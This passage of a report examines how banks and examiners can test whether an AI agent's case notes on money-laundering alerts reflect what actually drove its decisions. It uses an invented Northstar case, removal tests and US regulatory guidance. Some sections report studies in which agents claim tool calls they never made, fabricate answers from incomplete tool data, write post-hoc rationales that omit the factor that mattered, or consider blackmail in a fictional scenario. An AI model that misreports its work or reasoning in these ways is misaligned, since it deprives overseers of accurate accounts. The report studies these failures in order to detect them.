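|---|---|---|
| The cited record exists | Looks up the invoice in the file | The agent did not invent the record |
| The record supports the claim | Compares the invoice with the wire | The claim is grounded |
| The claimed tool call ran | Searches the tool log | The agent made the request it reports |
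| Removing the cited reason changes the disposition | Reruns the case without the invoice | The invoice influenced the decision |
| Changing an uncited factor does not change the disposition | Reruns the case without the earlier closure | The note does not hide that influence |

Ordinary software can look up records, compare figures and search the tool log without running the agent again. Reruns take more computation, but they are the only checks here that provide evidence about what caused the decision. The matched-pair audit of customers' names is one way to change a factor that the rationale doesn't cite.

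### Records, claims and tool calls

A citation can support a claim even if the model got the claim from somewhere else. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls it post-rationalization when a model writes an answer and then attaches a passage that fits it.

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) shows how weak the connection can be between a model's answer and the source it cites. A small open-weight model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then pasted four words of that answer into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the Ledger article was still there. Citations switched to the document with the pasted words in 9% to 15%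 of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 3% on a set based on other web pages. Similarly, an agent might attach the Northstar invoice to its note because the invoice and the wire show the same amount.

Tool calls need their own check because agents sometimes report results they never requested. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) found this in 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. Much of it came from the test software, which ended a run once the model wrote a final answer, even if the same text also requested a tool. The study also tested old models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) proposes that the software running the tools sign a receipt for each call, with a digital fingerprint of the input and output. The model can't forge a receipt because it never has the signing key.

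A tool call can also run but return incomplete data. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) introduced tool faults into 2,100 runs of four agents. When a tool was set to return a shortened but plausible result, the agents asserted a wrong or unsupported answer in 38% of runs. When the system refused access to a file, they did so in 15% of runs, and mostly reported that they couldn't get the data. One agent received half of the rows in a company's revenue data and gave their sum, $32,000, as the total revenue, which was actually $48,750.

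Suppose the Northstar agent's transaction tool returned only the first two deposits. A note that gave the cash total as $18,700 would match the tool log. To catch the error, the bank would have to compare the note with the original account records.

### What OpenAI's validator accepts

The validator in OpenAI's Northstar tutorial checks that every cited transaction number belongs to the case and that the agent called all three required tools. It then recalculates the two signals from the case file and rejects any assessment whose figures differ.

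The tutorial tests the validator with deliberate errors. One test changes the cash total to $50,000 but keeps the genuine transaction numbers. Others cite a transaction that doesn't exist, leave out a tool call, or have the model authorise its own draft report. The validator rejects all four. Its check on tool calls is fairly weak because it looks only for the names of the tools the agent called. At the later drafting stage, the code also requires an output for each call.

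The validator doesn't check the agent's recommendation, which can be routine review, enhanced review or escalation. The tutorial's ready-made assessment would still pass if someone changed only its recommendation from escalation to routine review. The validator also requires the same two findings with the same figures for every recommendation, so the findings can't explain why the agent chose one over another.

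By default, the tutorial uses ordinary code instead of a model to fill in the assessment, including the recommendation to escalate, and lists the three tools as simulated calls. This assessment passes every check, although no model made a decision for it to explain. This is not a flaw in the tutorial, because OpenAI clearly labels the shortcut and leaves the narrative and the disposition to a qualified reviewer. But a 100% pass rate on such a validator would not be evidence that a bank's agent gives faithful rationales.

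### Removing records from the Northstar file

In the altered Northstar case, the agent closed the alert and its note cited only the invoice. Suppose the bank runs the complete file 20 times, then runs it 20 times without the invoice and 20 times without the earlier closure, with these invented results:

| File | Alerts closed | Effect of the missing record | 95% interval for the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
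| Complete | 18 of 20 (90%) | | |
| Without the invoice, which the note cites | 17 of 20 (85%) | 5 points | −17 to 27 points |
| Without the earlier closure, which the note omits | 6 of 20 (30%) | 60 points | 30 to 77 points |

The difference in closure rates is 5 percentage points for the invoice (90 − 85) and 60 for the earlier closure (90 − 30). The note therefore cites the invoice, which made little measurable difference, and omits the earlier closure, which made a large one. It would still pass the checks on records and claims, because the invoice exists and the amounts match. Even a probe that detected the decision early would not show which record mattered.

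The runs without the earlier closure also show that the invoice wasn't enough to close the alert reliably, because the invoice was still in the file and the agent closed the alert in only 6 of 20 runs. *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (2026) studies another kind of alert and tests more directly whether the cited evidence is enough. It gives the model only the evidence it cited and checks whether the model reaches the same decision.

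The bank needs the 20 runs on the complete file as well as the archived decision, because that decision might have been unusual. Khan and Bhuyan's study shows how misleading a test without such a baseline can be. In one version, the researchers chose to alter passages that the model was already citing elsewhere in its answer, so the citation rate before the change was 100%. The model cited the altered passage in 79% to 90% of cases, which would look like a large effect without that baseline.

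### How far to trust 20 runs

With so few runs, even the usual error margin is unreliable. For a rate p from n runs, the textbook 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n].

For 18 closures in 20 runs, the normal-approximation interval is 77% to 103%, but a rate can't exceed 100%. If the agent closed all 20, the interval would shrink to a single point, wrongly implying that the bank could be certain the agent always closes the alert. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, 2025) found in simulations that such intervals are usually too narrow with small samples. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval. For 18 closures in 20 runs, the Wilson interval is 70% to 97%. The intervals in the Northstar table combine Wilson intervals for the two rates.

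The bank can be confident that the earlier closure mattered. If it had made no difference, a gap as large as 18 against 6 would occur about once in 4,000 such tests. The invoice result is much less certain, since the invoice might have no effect or might raise the closure rate by a quarter. The bank would need nearly 700 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop from 90% to 85%.

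Showing that an uncited factor doesn't matter also takes many runs, because a small sample can easily miss an effect. The bank should decide in advance what size of effect it can ignore. If it chooses 10 percentage points, it needs about 70 runs of each version before the confidence interval for the difference fits inside that limit, even if the agent closes exactly 90% of the alerts in both.

A record's effect can also depend on what else is in the file. Suppose the bank adds 20 runs with neither the invoice nor the earlier closure, and the agent closes the alert in one of them. The invoice raises the closure rate by 5 points when the earlier closure is present, but by 25 points when it is absent (from 1 in 20 to 6 in 20). The agent may be relying on the invoice mainly when there is no earlier closure. The note would be more accurate for a customer with no earlier closure, but for Northstar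 it still omits the record that mattered most.

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, extended this approach to all the main factors in a question. They changed or removed each factor, ran each version 50 times, and compared the factor's effect with how often the model's explanations mentioned it. To measure the effect, they used a formula that also works with more than two possible answers:

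effect = Σ P′(d) × log[P′(d) / P(d)].

P(d) is the probability of answer d with the original text, P′(d) is its probability with the changed text, and the sum is over all answers. For Northstar, the earlier closure's effect is 0.3 × log(0.3/0.9) + 0.7 × log(0.7/0.1), or about 1.03, while the invoice's is about 0.01. The agent mentions the invoice in its notes but not the earlier closure.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed a similar mismatch on a medical exam question about a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. The patient's mental state on arrival had the largest effect on the model's answer (0.32), but none of its explanations mentioned it. At least 96% mentioned her vital signs and her refusal of further treatment, which had effects of 0.07 and 0.10. The study covered only 30 medical questions and used models from 2024 or earlier.

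### A removal test on synthetic money-laundering alerts

Torres and colleagues applied a removal test to money-laundering alerts in April 2026. Their main dataset contains 20,000 synthetic alerts, which its creators sampled from a statistical model of a real bank's data. They also used a simulator that plants known laundering patterns among ordinary payments. They compared three versions of their system:

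- The language model alone, which saw a summary of the alert and some of the transactions.
- The model with retrieval, which also received policy documents, customer information and similar past cases, each with an identifier to cite.
- The full system, which added counterfactual checks. It identified the reasons the model gave for its decision, proposed small changes to them, and reran the model on the changed alert.

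Faithfulness under removal was tested by taking out an important piece of evidence that the model had cited and running the model again. The model passed if it stopped citing that evidence and changed its rationale or decision in the expected direction.

| Measure | Model alone | With retrieval | With retrieval and counterfactual checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation validity (the cited record exists) | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
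| Evidence support (the record contains the stated facts) | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Faithfulness under removal | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Alerts with a valid change that would reverse the outcome | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Numerical inconsistencies | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Invented policy claims | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Share of escalations that were right (precision) | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Share of suspicious alerts escalated (recall) | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

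With retrieval, 96% of citations pointed to a real record, but the model passed only 57% of the removal tests. Adding the counterfactual checks raised citation validity by 2 points but faithfulness by 19. So a bank can't infer faithfulness from citation validity, or the reverse. Even the full system, with almost perfect citations, failed about a quarter of the removal tests.

The full system's score may be inflated because its design includes the same kind of check used to score it. Torres and colleagues built it to rerun altered alerts and keep only the changes to which the model's rationale responded properly. A fairer comparison would use a test that the system does not already run, such as changing a record that the model never cited. None of the measures in the table does this, so an agent that relied on earlier closures without mentioning them could score well on all of them.

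The removal score is also easier to pass than the Northstar test because the model's decision doesn't have to change when its rationale does. Part of the score may reflect better citations, since a verifier rejects references to records that are no longer there. In the measure of changes that would reverse the outcome, a separate set of rules or a small scoring model stands in for the agent, so a change can count as valid even if the agent's own disposition would stay the same.

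Torres and colleagues don't name the language models. They describe one as large and general-purpose and the other as smaller and cheaper, but the table doesn't show which produced the results. They refer readers to a section on the counterfactual protocol, but the paper has no such section. They define stability as how often a decision stays the same after an irrelevant change but don't report a result for it, so some of the apparent sensitivity to evidence could be random variation. They acknowledge that gains on synthetic alerts may not carry over to a real bank. Their figures are therefore better evidence that citation quality and faithfulness can diverge than of how faithful a bank's agent would be.

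### Editing the reasoning instead of the file

A tester can also leave the file unchanged and alter what the agent writes while reasoning. Khanzadeh (2026) did this in four steps in *Project Ariadne*, using an agent based on GPT-4o.

1. The agent answers a question and writes out its reasoning.
2. Another model rewrites the first step so that it contradicts the original.
3. The agent continues from the altered step to a new answer.
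4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rates how similar the two answers are, from 0 to 1.

The faithfulness score is 1 minus the similarity between the agent's answers before and after the edit. Khanzadeh counts a violation when the answers are nearly identical despite a substantial edit. The violation rate was 92% for general knowledge, 96% for science and 20% for mathematics. In one case, the altered first step denied that humans cause global warming, but the agent's final answer barely changed (similarity 0.97).

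Khanzadeh concludes that the reasoning on factual questions is mostly for show, but the numbers behind this are hard to interpret. The experiment's description mentions 500 questions, while the discussion covers 30 traces with an overall violation rate of 77%. The percentages given for three categories (92, 96 and 20) would require at least 40 traces, so they can't come from those 30 alone.

The answer may also stay the same because the agent notices the false step and corrects it, an explanation Khanzadeh partly accepts. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) inserted wrong steps, false facts and random characters into the reasoning of nine open-weight models. The models usually recovered, often after expressing doubt with words such as "wait", and some kinds of interference made their reasoning more than three times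 as long. If an agent writes that the altered step is wrong and works out the answer again, its reasoning may well be affecting the result. A tester therefore has to read what the agent wrote after the edit as well as compare the answers.

The agent can't recall the answer to an alert the way it can recall a fact about global warming, but it can still check the file. If a tester changes "The invoice matches the wire" to "The invoice does not match the wire", the agent can compare the two amounts again and discard the edit. The test then wouldn't show whether the invoice or the earlier closure decided the case.

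An edit to a model's reasoning may have little effect simply because the model would never have written it. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied models that chose whether to blackmail someone in a fictional scenario. Handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail changed the models' behaviour only slightly. The effects were much larger when the researchers let the model generate many possible next sentences and picked one with the intended meaning. Deleting a sentence often didn't remove its idea from the reasoning, because the models tended to repeat the idea later.

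The same study suggests that a bank running a removal test should restart the investigation from the beginning after removing the earlier closure, because a saved trace or summary may still carry the closure's influence. The researchers took 40 exam questions on which a professor's hint had swayed a model, and copied parts of reasoning that never mentioned the hint into a prompt without it. The more they copied, the more often the model chose the hinted answer. Editing a trace is possible only if the model returns it.

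### Overlapping evidence and unnatural files

A removal test can miss an influence if the file contains the same fact twice. Suppose the wire's payment description includes the invoice number and amount. The agent could then close the alert for the same reason even with the invoice removed. The 5-point effect of removing the invoice would show that the agent didn't need that document, but not that the information in it was irrelevant to the decision.

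Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in *One Fact, Many Places*, using questions about long documents. They selected facts that appeared in more than one place and that the models had used to answer correctly. GPT-6.1 Sol still answered 94% of 32 questions correctly when they hid only the location listed in the benchmark, but only 53% when they hid every copy they had found. Copies were especially common in financial reports, where they affected 14 of 26 questions. Hiding all the copies tests whether the model depends on the fact, but no combination of removals can show which copy it read.

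The bank should therefore remove the invoice and the payment description together before deciding that the purchase didn't matter. The earlier closure may also be recorded elsewhere, such as in a customer summary based on it. If so, deleting only the old alert could understate the closure's influence, which could be more than 60 points.

The opposite error is also possible, because a change can affect the decision for reasons unrelated to the record's content. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) warns that removing even a comma can change a model's answer, and that unnatural text can make it refuse a task. If the Northstar file refers to an earlier alert that has been removed, the agent might escalate because the file looks incomplete.

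The bank can test for this by removing a record that should be irrelevant, such as an old change of address, and measuring how much the closure rate changes. It can also replace a record instead of deleting it, as with old dispositions. Substituting an invoice for $14,000 in the same format would show whether the matching amount affects the agent's decision. The invented Northstar results are somewhat reassuring, since removing the invoice also left a gap in the file but led to only one fewer closure.

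### What the tests cost

The Northstar test took 60 investigations to examine two records. To test every record separately, a bank needs one version of the file for each record, plus the complete file. *Jevidence* (2026) notes the same requirement for a method that removes one part of a document at a time. That method needs only one run per version because it reads the probability of each answer directly from the model. A bank that sees only the disposition has to run each version repeatedly. With 12 records and 20 runs of each version, one alert would take 13 × 20 = 260 investigations.

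Torres and colleagues suggest saving money by reserving the full procedure for the riskiest or most ambiguous alerts and running one or two counterfactual checks on each. This makes sense for helping investigators, but it would leave out most routine closures. A bank that wants to know whether its closure notes are faithful should also check a random sample of them.

Shorter tests may help to decide what to examine further. Usman (2026), in *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context*, gave agents two opposing sets of five documents and used the difference in their decisions to predict how they would respond to sets of 45. For three versions of the Codex agent, the short and long tests produced very similar rankings (a correlation of 0.951). However, no individual effect in the long test was statistically significant, and all the documents were synthetic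 and about remote work.

A bank can also spread its runs over many alerts. Matton and colleagues combined results from similar questions, assuming that the same kind of factor has a similar-sized effect in each. A bank with 200 alerts that have an earlier closure on file could run each alert once with the closure and once without it, as in the name audit. This would estimate the closure's average effect across those alerts, but it would be very weak evidence about Northstar.

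### From repeated runs to one past decision

Even after 20 runs of the Northstar file, we can't be sure what happened in the run that the bank archived. If those runs are typical, at least 12 of the 18 closures depended on the earlier closure, by the formula that Guan and colleagues use for hints. At most 14 did, because the agent failed to close the alert in only 14 of the runs without it. The chance that the archived closure depended on the earlier one is therefore 67% to 78%, before allowing for sampling error. For the invoice, the same calculation gives 1 to 3 closures out of 18, or 6% to 17%.

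This calculation is meaningful only if the reruns reproduce the original conditions. A news search may return different articles a year later, and the customer file may have changed. The bank can handle both by saving every tool output and feeding the saved copies to the agent. It also needs the same model, instructions and settings. If the provider has withdrawn the model, a rerun on its successor tests a different system, so the bank has to run its removal tests while the original model is still available.

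## What United States bank rules say about a model's own explanation

American regulators tell banks how to check their models and how to document decisions about suspicious activity, but neither set of instructions addresses whether the Northstar case note reflects how the agent reached its decision. The current guidance on models does not cover language-model agents, and the documentation standard concerns whether a decision is reasonable rather than what caused it. This section draws on regulators' documents, law firms' summaries and the trade press. The figures about Northstar are invented.

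### How the guidance came to leave agents out

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk management. It covers how a bank develops, validates, monitors and governs its models. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. The FDIC, the third federal bank regulator, adopted the guidance in 2017, and in 2021 the three agencies added a statement on anti-money-laundering systems.

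*Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a memo by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, describes the 2011 text as highly specific. That text told banks, for example, to review or validate each model at least once a year. The 2021 statement called the 2011 guidance nonbinding and left each bank to work out which of its anti-money-laundering systems were models. However, it said that a simple stand-alone tool that flags transactions on a single factor was not a model.

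The agencies replaced both documents on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, defines a model as a complex quantitative method that turns data into quantitative estimates, and excludes deterministic rules. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It leaves banks to choose controls for these systems using their general risk management and governance practices.

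The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it. Under another footnote, supervisors may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices.

In a case like Northstar's, a bank might use three kinds of software, and the new guidance covers only one of them.

| Software | Before 17 April 2026 | Since 17 April 2026 |
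|---|---|---|
| A fixed rule that counts cash deposits just under $10,000 | Each bank decided whether it was a model | Outside, as a deterministic rule |
| A statistical model that scores the customer | Inside | Inside |
| A language-model agent that closes the alert | Unclear, since the text predated such systems and required a quantitative output | Outside, by name |

First National Bank of Omaha, with $34.6 billion in assets, is large enough for the guidance to be relevant. The guidance would apply to a statistical model that raises the bank's alerts, but not to the agents that investigate them.

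The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (Bulletin 2026-13), which accompanied the new guidance, says the agencies plan to issue a request for information "in the near future" about model risk, and in particular about banks' use of generative and agentic AI. They don't appear to have issued it by early December 2026, although a notice could have gone out with little press coverage.

### Design: conceptual soundness

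The principles in the guidance are still worth applying to an agent. According to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the OCC's later framework for AI treats some of them as principles that may be instructive for these systems.

To judge conceptual soundness, a validator assesses and documents a model's design, including its main assumptions, the choice of data and the tests its developers ran. For the Northstar agent, this would cover the language model, the standing instructions, the tools and the kinds of record the software retrieves. The validator can get all of this from the developers and the configuration files. If the agent writes that it "considers only current activity", that sentence is an output and can't establish how the system works. The tool log might show that the agent fetches every earlier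 disposition on the customer, and the validator would then have to find out what the agent does with them.

The agent's account can be a useful lead, but it is better evidence against a design than for it. Suppose one note cites the surname of Northstar's owner as a reason for concern. The validator should investigate, even if a later rerun finds no effect on the disposition, because the model evidently received the surname and presented it as a reason. A thousand notes that never mention a surname don't provide comparable reassurance, because models in the loan and hiring experiments rarely cited the personal details that had changed their decisions.

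When a model is too complex for a validator to evaluate its theory directly, the Federal Reserve suggests that interpretability measures or benchmarking against other models may be more practical. SHAP values are one such interpretability measure for a scoring model. For an agent, a removal test is closer to what the guidance describes than a case note is.

When a bank buys software, the vendor may keep the code, data or methods private. The guidance acknowledges this but still considers it sound practice for the bank to understand the product's design, development data and performance. If an agent explains each decision fluently, the bank's staff may think they have this understanding when they only know what the agent tends to write.

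### Results: outcomes analysis

Outcomes analysis compares a model's predictions with what happened. This is hard for alerts because a bank seldom learns the truth about a customer whose alert it closed.

Suppose an agent decides 1,000 alerts, escalating 50 and closing 950, and investigators later confirm 40 of the escalations. The bank then knows that 80% of the escalations were right, but not how many of the closures were. To check the closures, it could give investigators the original records for a random 200 of them, without the agent's notes, because relying on the notes would mean judging the agent by its own account. If the investigators find 2 wrong closures, the estimated error rate is 1%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 0.3% to 3.6%, or between 3 and 34 wrong closures among the 950.

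Even if all 200 closures were right, the notes would remain untested, because the agent could have closed every alert for a sound reason that it didn't write down. A bank can test the notes by treating each one as a separate prediction. The invoice note implies that the invoice mattered, but the invented removal test did not support that. The note would therefore do badly in this kind of outcomes analysis, whether or not closing the alert was right.

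### Change over time: monitoring

The guidance describes monitoring as a check on whether a model still performs as expected when products, customers, data or markets change. A rented language model may itself change too. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra's traces were less informative than its predecessor's, so a bank that upgraded could lose some of the evidence it relied on even if the agent's alert decisions were just as accurate.

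A bank could monitor the text of its agent's notes, for instance by counting how many cite an earlier closure, and investigate any sudden shift. But the agent can change how it reaches decisions while the count stays steady. Suppose 80% of closure notes cite a supplier's invoice both before and after an upgrade. Swapping the earlier closure for an escalation changes the disposition in 5% of a test set of alerts before the upgrade and in 25% after it. The agent now relies on old dispositions far more, but the notes alone wouldn't show this. To detect it, the bank has to repeat the swap on the same alerts after each upgrade.

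Average figures can also hide rare failures. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the OCC's framework suggests monitoring both average performance and low-frequency events that could cause material harm. If an agent misreads one kind of structuring, the error might affect very few of a bank's alerts, and the agent's notes on those alerts would probably look as competent as its other notes.

### Independent challenge

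The Federal Reserve uses the term "effective challenge" to mean critical analysis of a model by people with the expertise to find faults, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get something changed.

An agent's explanation can't meet that description. If the bank asks the Northstar agent to criticise its own closure, it gets more text from the system under review. A second agent might find real mistakes, but its agreement is weaker evidence if it runs on the same base model or has read the first agent's note. The guidance also warns of aggregate risk when several models depend on common assumptions, data or methods. A second agent would also have no authority to stop a bank from using the first, and the guidance refers to "individuals" with influence in the organisation.

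A human validator can also lose independence by starting from the agent's account. A validator who reads the Northstar note first may spend an hour confirming that the invoice exists and matches the wire. One who starts with the raw file and the tool log is more likely to ask why the agent fetched the earlier alert. The 2011 guidance did more to protect validators than the current text does. For example, it suggested that banks tie validators' pay to the quality of their validations, while the current text calls only for sufficient independence.

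### What the anti-money-laundering manual asks of a decision

The guidance on models covers documentation only briefly. It notes that adequate documentation supports continuity and helps a bank track recommendations, responses and exceptions. These records cover a model over its lifetime. The standard for documenting a single decision comes from the FFIEC's anti-money-laundering examination manual.

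Examiners check whether each decision they sample is reasonable and adequately documented. FinCEN does not require a bank to document a decision not to file a suspicious activity report, and if the bank chooses to, a short statement is usually enough.

An examiner applying this standard mostly checks whether a note is plausible and grounded, and may also judge whether the decision was correct, as those terms are used for Northstar. But the standard doesn't require the examiner to check whether the reason in the note produced the decision. Omitting this check made some sense with human analysts, since an examiner could interview the analyst who signed the note. A Northstar note that gave a believable source for the cash and cited a supporting document could pass even though the agent had followed the earlier closure.

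Cain points out in *Preparing for AI Governance Examinations*, an article from an accounting firm, that the FFIEC has not issued an examination booklet on AI, so examiners must apply the existing manual to an agent's notes. The short statement that satisfies FinCEN is also too little for a later test. It records that the bank made a decision, but two sentences don't contain enough information to rerun the alert.

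The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* (2026) proposes a more demanding exercise, in which an organisation picks one real outcome that AI influenced and tries to reconstruct it within a short time from records that someone else can check. It must establish what the system received, what it produced, who reviewed the result, what changed afterwards and which version was in use. To do this for Northstar, a bank would need the customer file as it stood that day, the tool outputs, the agent's first draft of the note, any edits by an analyst, and the names of the model and the instructions.

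The drill doesn't cover why the system reached its result. A bank could pass it with an unfaithful note, since the note would be just another of the system's outputs. But the same records would let the bank restore the original conditions and run a removal test, which it couldn't do with an archive of notes.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026, the OCC gave its examiners a framework for reviewing banks' use of AI. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), Bulletin 2026-54, calls the technology "super intelligence", following an executive order of that autumn. The OCC defines the term to cover the systems that federal law already calls artificial intelligence, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The term does not imply a system more intelligent than people. According to a footnote, the framework is more applicable to generative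 and agentic systems, since the April principles already apply to the others.

Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework sets no supervisory expectations and that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. Banks may still follow it in practice. Schroeder's *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026) notes that banks typically comply closely with such guidance even though it isn't legally binding.

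The framework has sixteen components in six groups. Several of them bear on an agent's explanations:

- Risk classification may take account of how explainable a system is, as well as the consequences of its decisions and whether the bank can reverse them.
- Data governance may extend to the data that a system creates, including prompts, outputs and logs, and to how long the bank keeps them.
- The compliance component warns that AI's complexity and opacity may make it harder to explain an outcome or detect a breach.
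- The range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing may depend on how material the use is.

The OCC groups testing with documentation and auditability under "Assurance", which it defines as evidence that a system's controls continue to operate effectively. Such evidence doesn't necessarily show how the agent reached a decision. A bank could prove that an analyst approved every closure, that the agent used only permitted tools and that nobody altered the log, and still not know whether the earlier closure or the invoice led to the agent's decision on the Northstar alert.

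The framework's executive summary and its description of the six groups do not distinguish a model's generated rationale from evidence of how the model reached its decision. An examiner who wants to make that distinction would have to do so under the components on testing and on documentation and auditability. For testing, the examiner could ask whether the bank has ever removed a cited record and rerun the case. For documentation, the examiner could request the tool outputs and model version behind a particular note.

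The framework's method of ranking risks may also lead banks to give explanations too little attention. It lets a bank classify a system by the consequences of failure, the authority the bank hands over and the degree of human oversight, instead of by technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. This is sensible for payments, but an agent that recommends a disposition and writes the case note for an analyst to sign might also count as internal drafting. A bank could then put it in a low tier and test it lightly, although its text would become the official reason for the decision. An agent that closes alerts without review would rank higher, even if it used the same model and wrote the same notes.

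The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework, and discloses that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content. A bank might attach the same sort of statement to a case note. Such a statement identifies who takes responsibility for the text, but not which parts the reviewer changed or why.

### The state supervisors' guide

State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks (Pape, 2026). Their umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), published its own examination guide seven weeks before the OCC. CSBS (2026) says the guide is meant to help state examiners assess the use and risks of AI at state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank financial companies, so it covers many firms that the OCC doesn't supervise.

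Pape says the guide contains questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. According to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026), the guide gives institutions a clearer view of how examiners may assess generative AI.

The documents an examiner requests about an agent's explanations probably matter more than the questions the examiner asks. If a state examiner asks, "Can the bank explain the agent's decisions?", the bank could answer yes and hand over 500 case notes. Neither the answer nor the notes would distinguish a generated rationale from evidence of how the agent decided. If the examiner instead asks for the full inputs and tool outputs behind ten of those notes, along with the results of any reruns, the bank has to show whether it has tested its explanations. That request does distinguish the two, and an examiner can make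 it without knowing how a language model works internally.

### Whether the exclusion leaves a gap

Supporters of the current approach argue that banks kept their duties when the agencies took agents out of the guidance. Sullivan & Cromwell write that generative and agentic tools remain subject to banks' general risk management and governance expectations. Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools to make sure these systems operate safely. Some officials also want to spare banks unnecessary work. Campbell (2026) reports in *Bowman* that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wants lighter regulation of low-risk uses of AI.

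There is a good practical argument on this side too, because models change so fast that detailed rules could soon be out of date. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, says that regulators have signalled this, but insists that banks must still deal with the risks.

American Banker's opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* takes the opposing view. It accepts that SR 11-7 suited conventional statistical models and that applying it rigidly to language models was slowing careful deployment, but objects that the agencies removed a framework without replacing it. Examiners will still ask a bank how it monitors, tests and challenges its agents, and each bank now has to work out an acceptable answer by itself. The article also notes that SR 11-7 gave each model a named owner and a validator, whereas agents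 work in networks where one agent's output becomes the next one's input. In the Northstar case, if one agent recommends closing the alert and another writes the note, it may be unclear who has to answer for a reason that neither agent acted on.

The same article cites a finding by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The Act determines which agency documents must go to Congress for review, and a document can qualify without binding anyone. The finding therefore does not establish the article's claim that the guidance carried full supervisory force whatever its label. But the article's wider point, that banks treated the guidance as an obligation, is consistent with Schroeder's remark about how they respond to such texts.

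Federal agencies spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, and in September a group of state attorneys general asked Congress to take the opposite approach (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). The OCC later issued a framework that narrows the gap for examiners at national banks but adds no duty for the banks.

The supporters are right that the existing principles are good enough to deal with a model's own explanation. Under effective challenge, an agent can't validate itself, and outcomes analysis extends naturally to removal tests. But the critics are right that nothing specific requires a bank to apply those principles to an agent. Suppose two banks use the same agent. One keeps only the case notes, while the other keeps every input and tool output and runs removal tests each quarter. Neither has departed from the April guidance, because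 it doesn't cover the agent. An examiner who objects to the first bank's practice would have to argue that it is unsafe or unsound, or that particular decisions were unreasonable or poorly documented.

The exclusion may matter less than the dispute suggests. Without the footnote, the guidance would apply to the first bank's agent but would still set no enforceable standard. A binding rule might not solve the problem either. If it required an explanation for every decision, the first bank would already comply, because its agent writes one each time. A rule requiring banks to keep the inputs, tool outputs and model version behind each decision would not guarantee faithful notes, but it would preserve what an examiner or the bank needs to test whether they are faithful.

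## What an examiner can infer from the log

Suppose an examiner asks the bank that closed the Northstar alert for everything it kept. How much an unfaithful case note matters depends on what the examiner wants to find out. Most of the experiments in this section tested shoppers, students and online volunteers, not examiners. One experiment used sanctions alerts on synthetic customers, and one source reports feedback from analysts at a real bank. The Northstar figures are invented.

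### Three questions about one closed alert

| Question | Records the examiner needs | Does an unfaithful rationale matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Was this disposition justified? | The customer file, transactions and bank policy as they stood that day | Hardly, if the examiner judges the evidence directly |
| Did the bank follow its procedure? | The tool log, approvals, edits to the note, and versions of the model and instructions | Only if the procedure limits what a decision may rest on or requires the real reasons |
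| Will the agent decide similar alerts properly? | Reruns on altered files and blind rechecks of closed alerts | Yes, because the examiner would be predicting from the wrong cause |

For the first question, suppose Northstar's file had also contained receipts for three honest cash sales, and the note had cited them. The receipts would justify closing the alert even if the agent had ignored them and followed the earlier closure. The invoice note doesn't justify closing the alert, because it doesn't explain where the cash came from. An examiner can make that objection without knowing how the agent works.

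An examiner can't always tell from the log whether the agent followed procedure. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) treats a case as auditable if someone can later work out which rules, evidence and model outputs led to its result. A tool log shows that the agent retrieved an earlier alert, but not whether that alert affected its decision. The tool log is enough to check many rules, such as a bank policy that an agent must open the customer profile before closing an alert. But if the policy is that an earlier closure is never enough by itself to justify closing an alert, the examiner has to know what the agent relied on, and an unfaithful note could conceal a breach.

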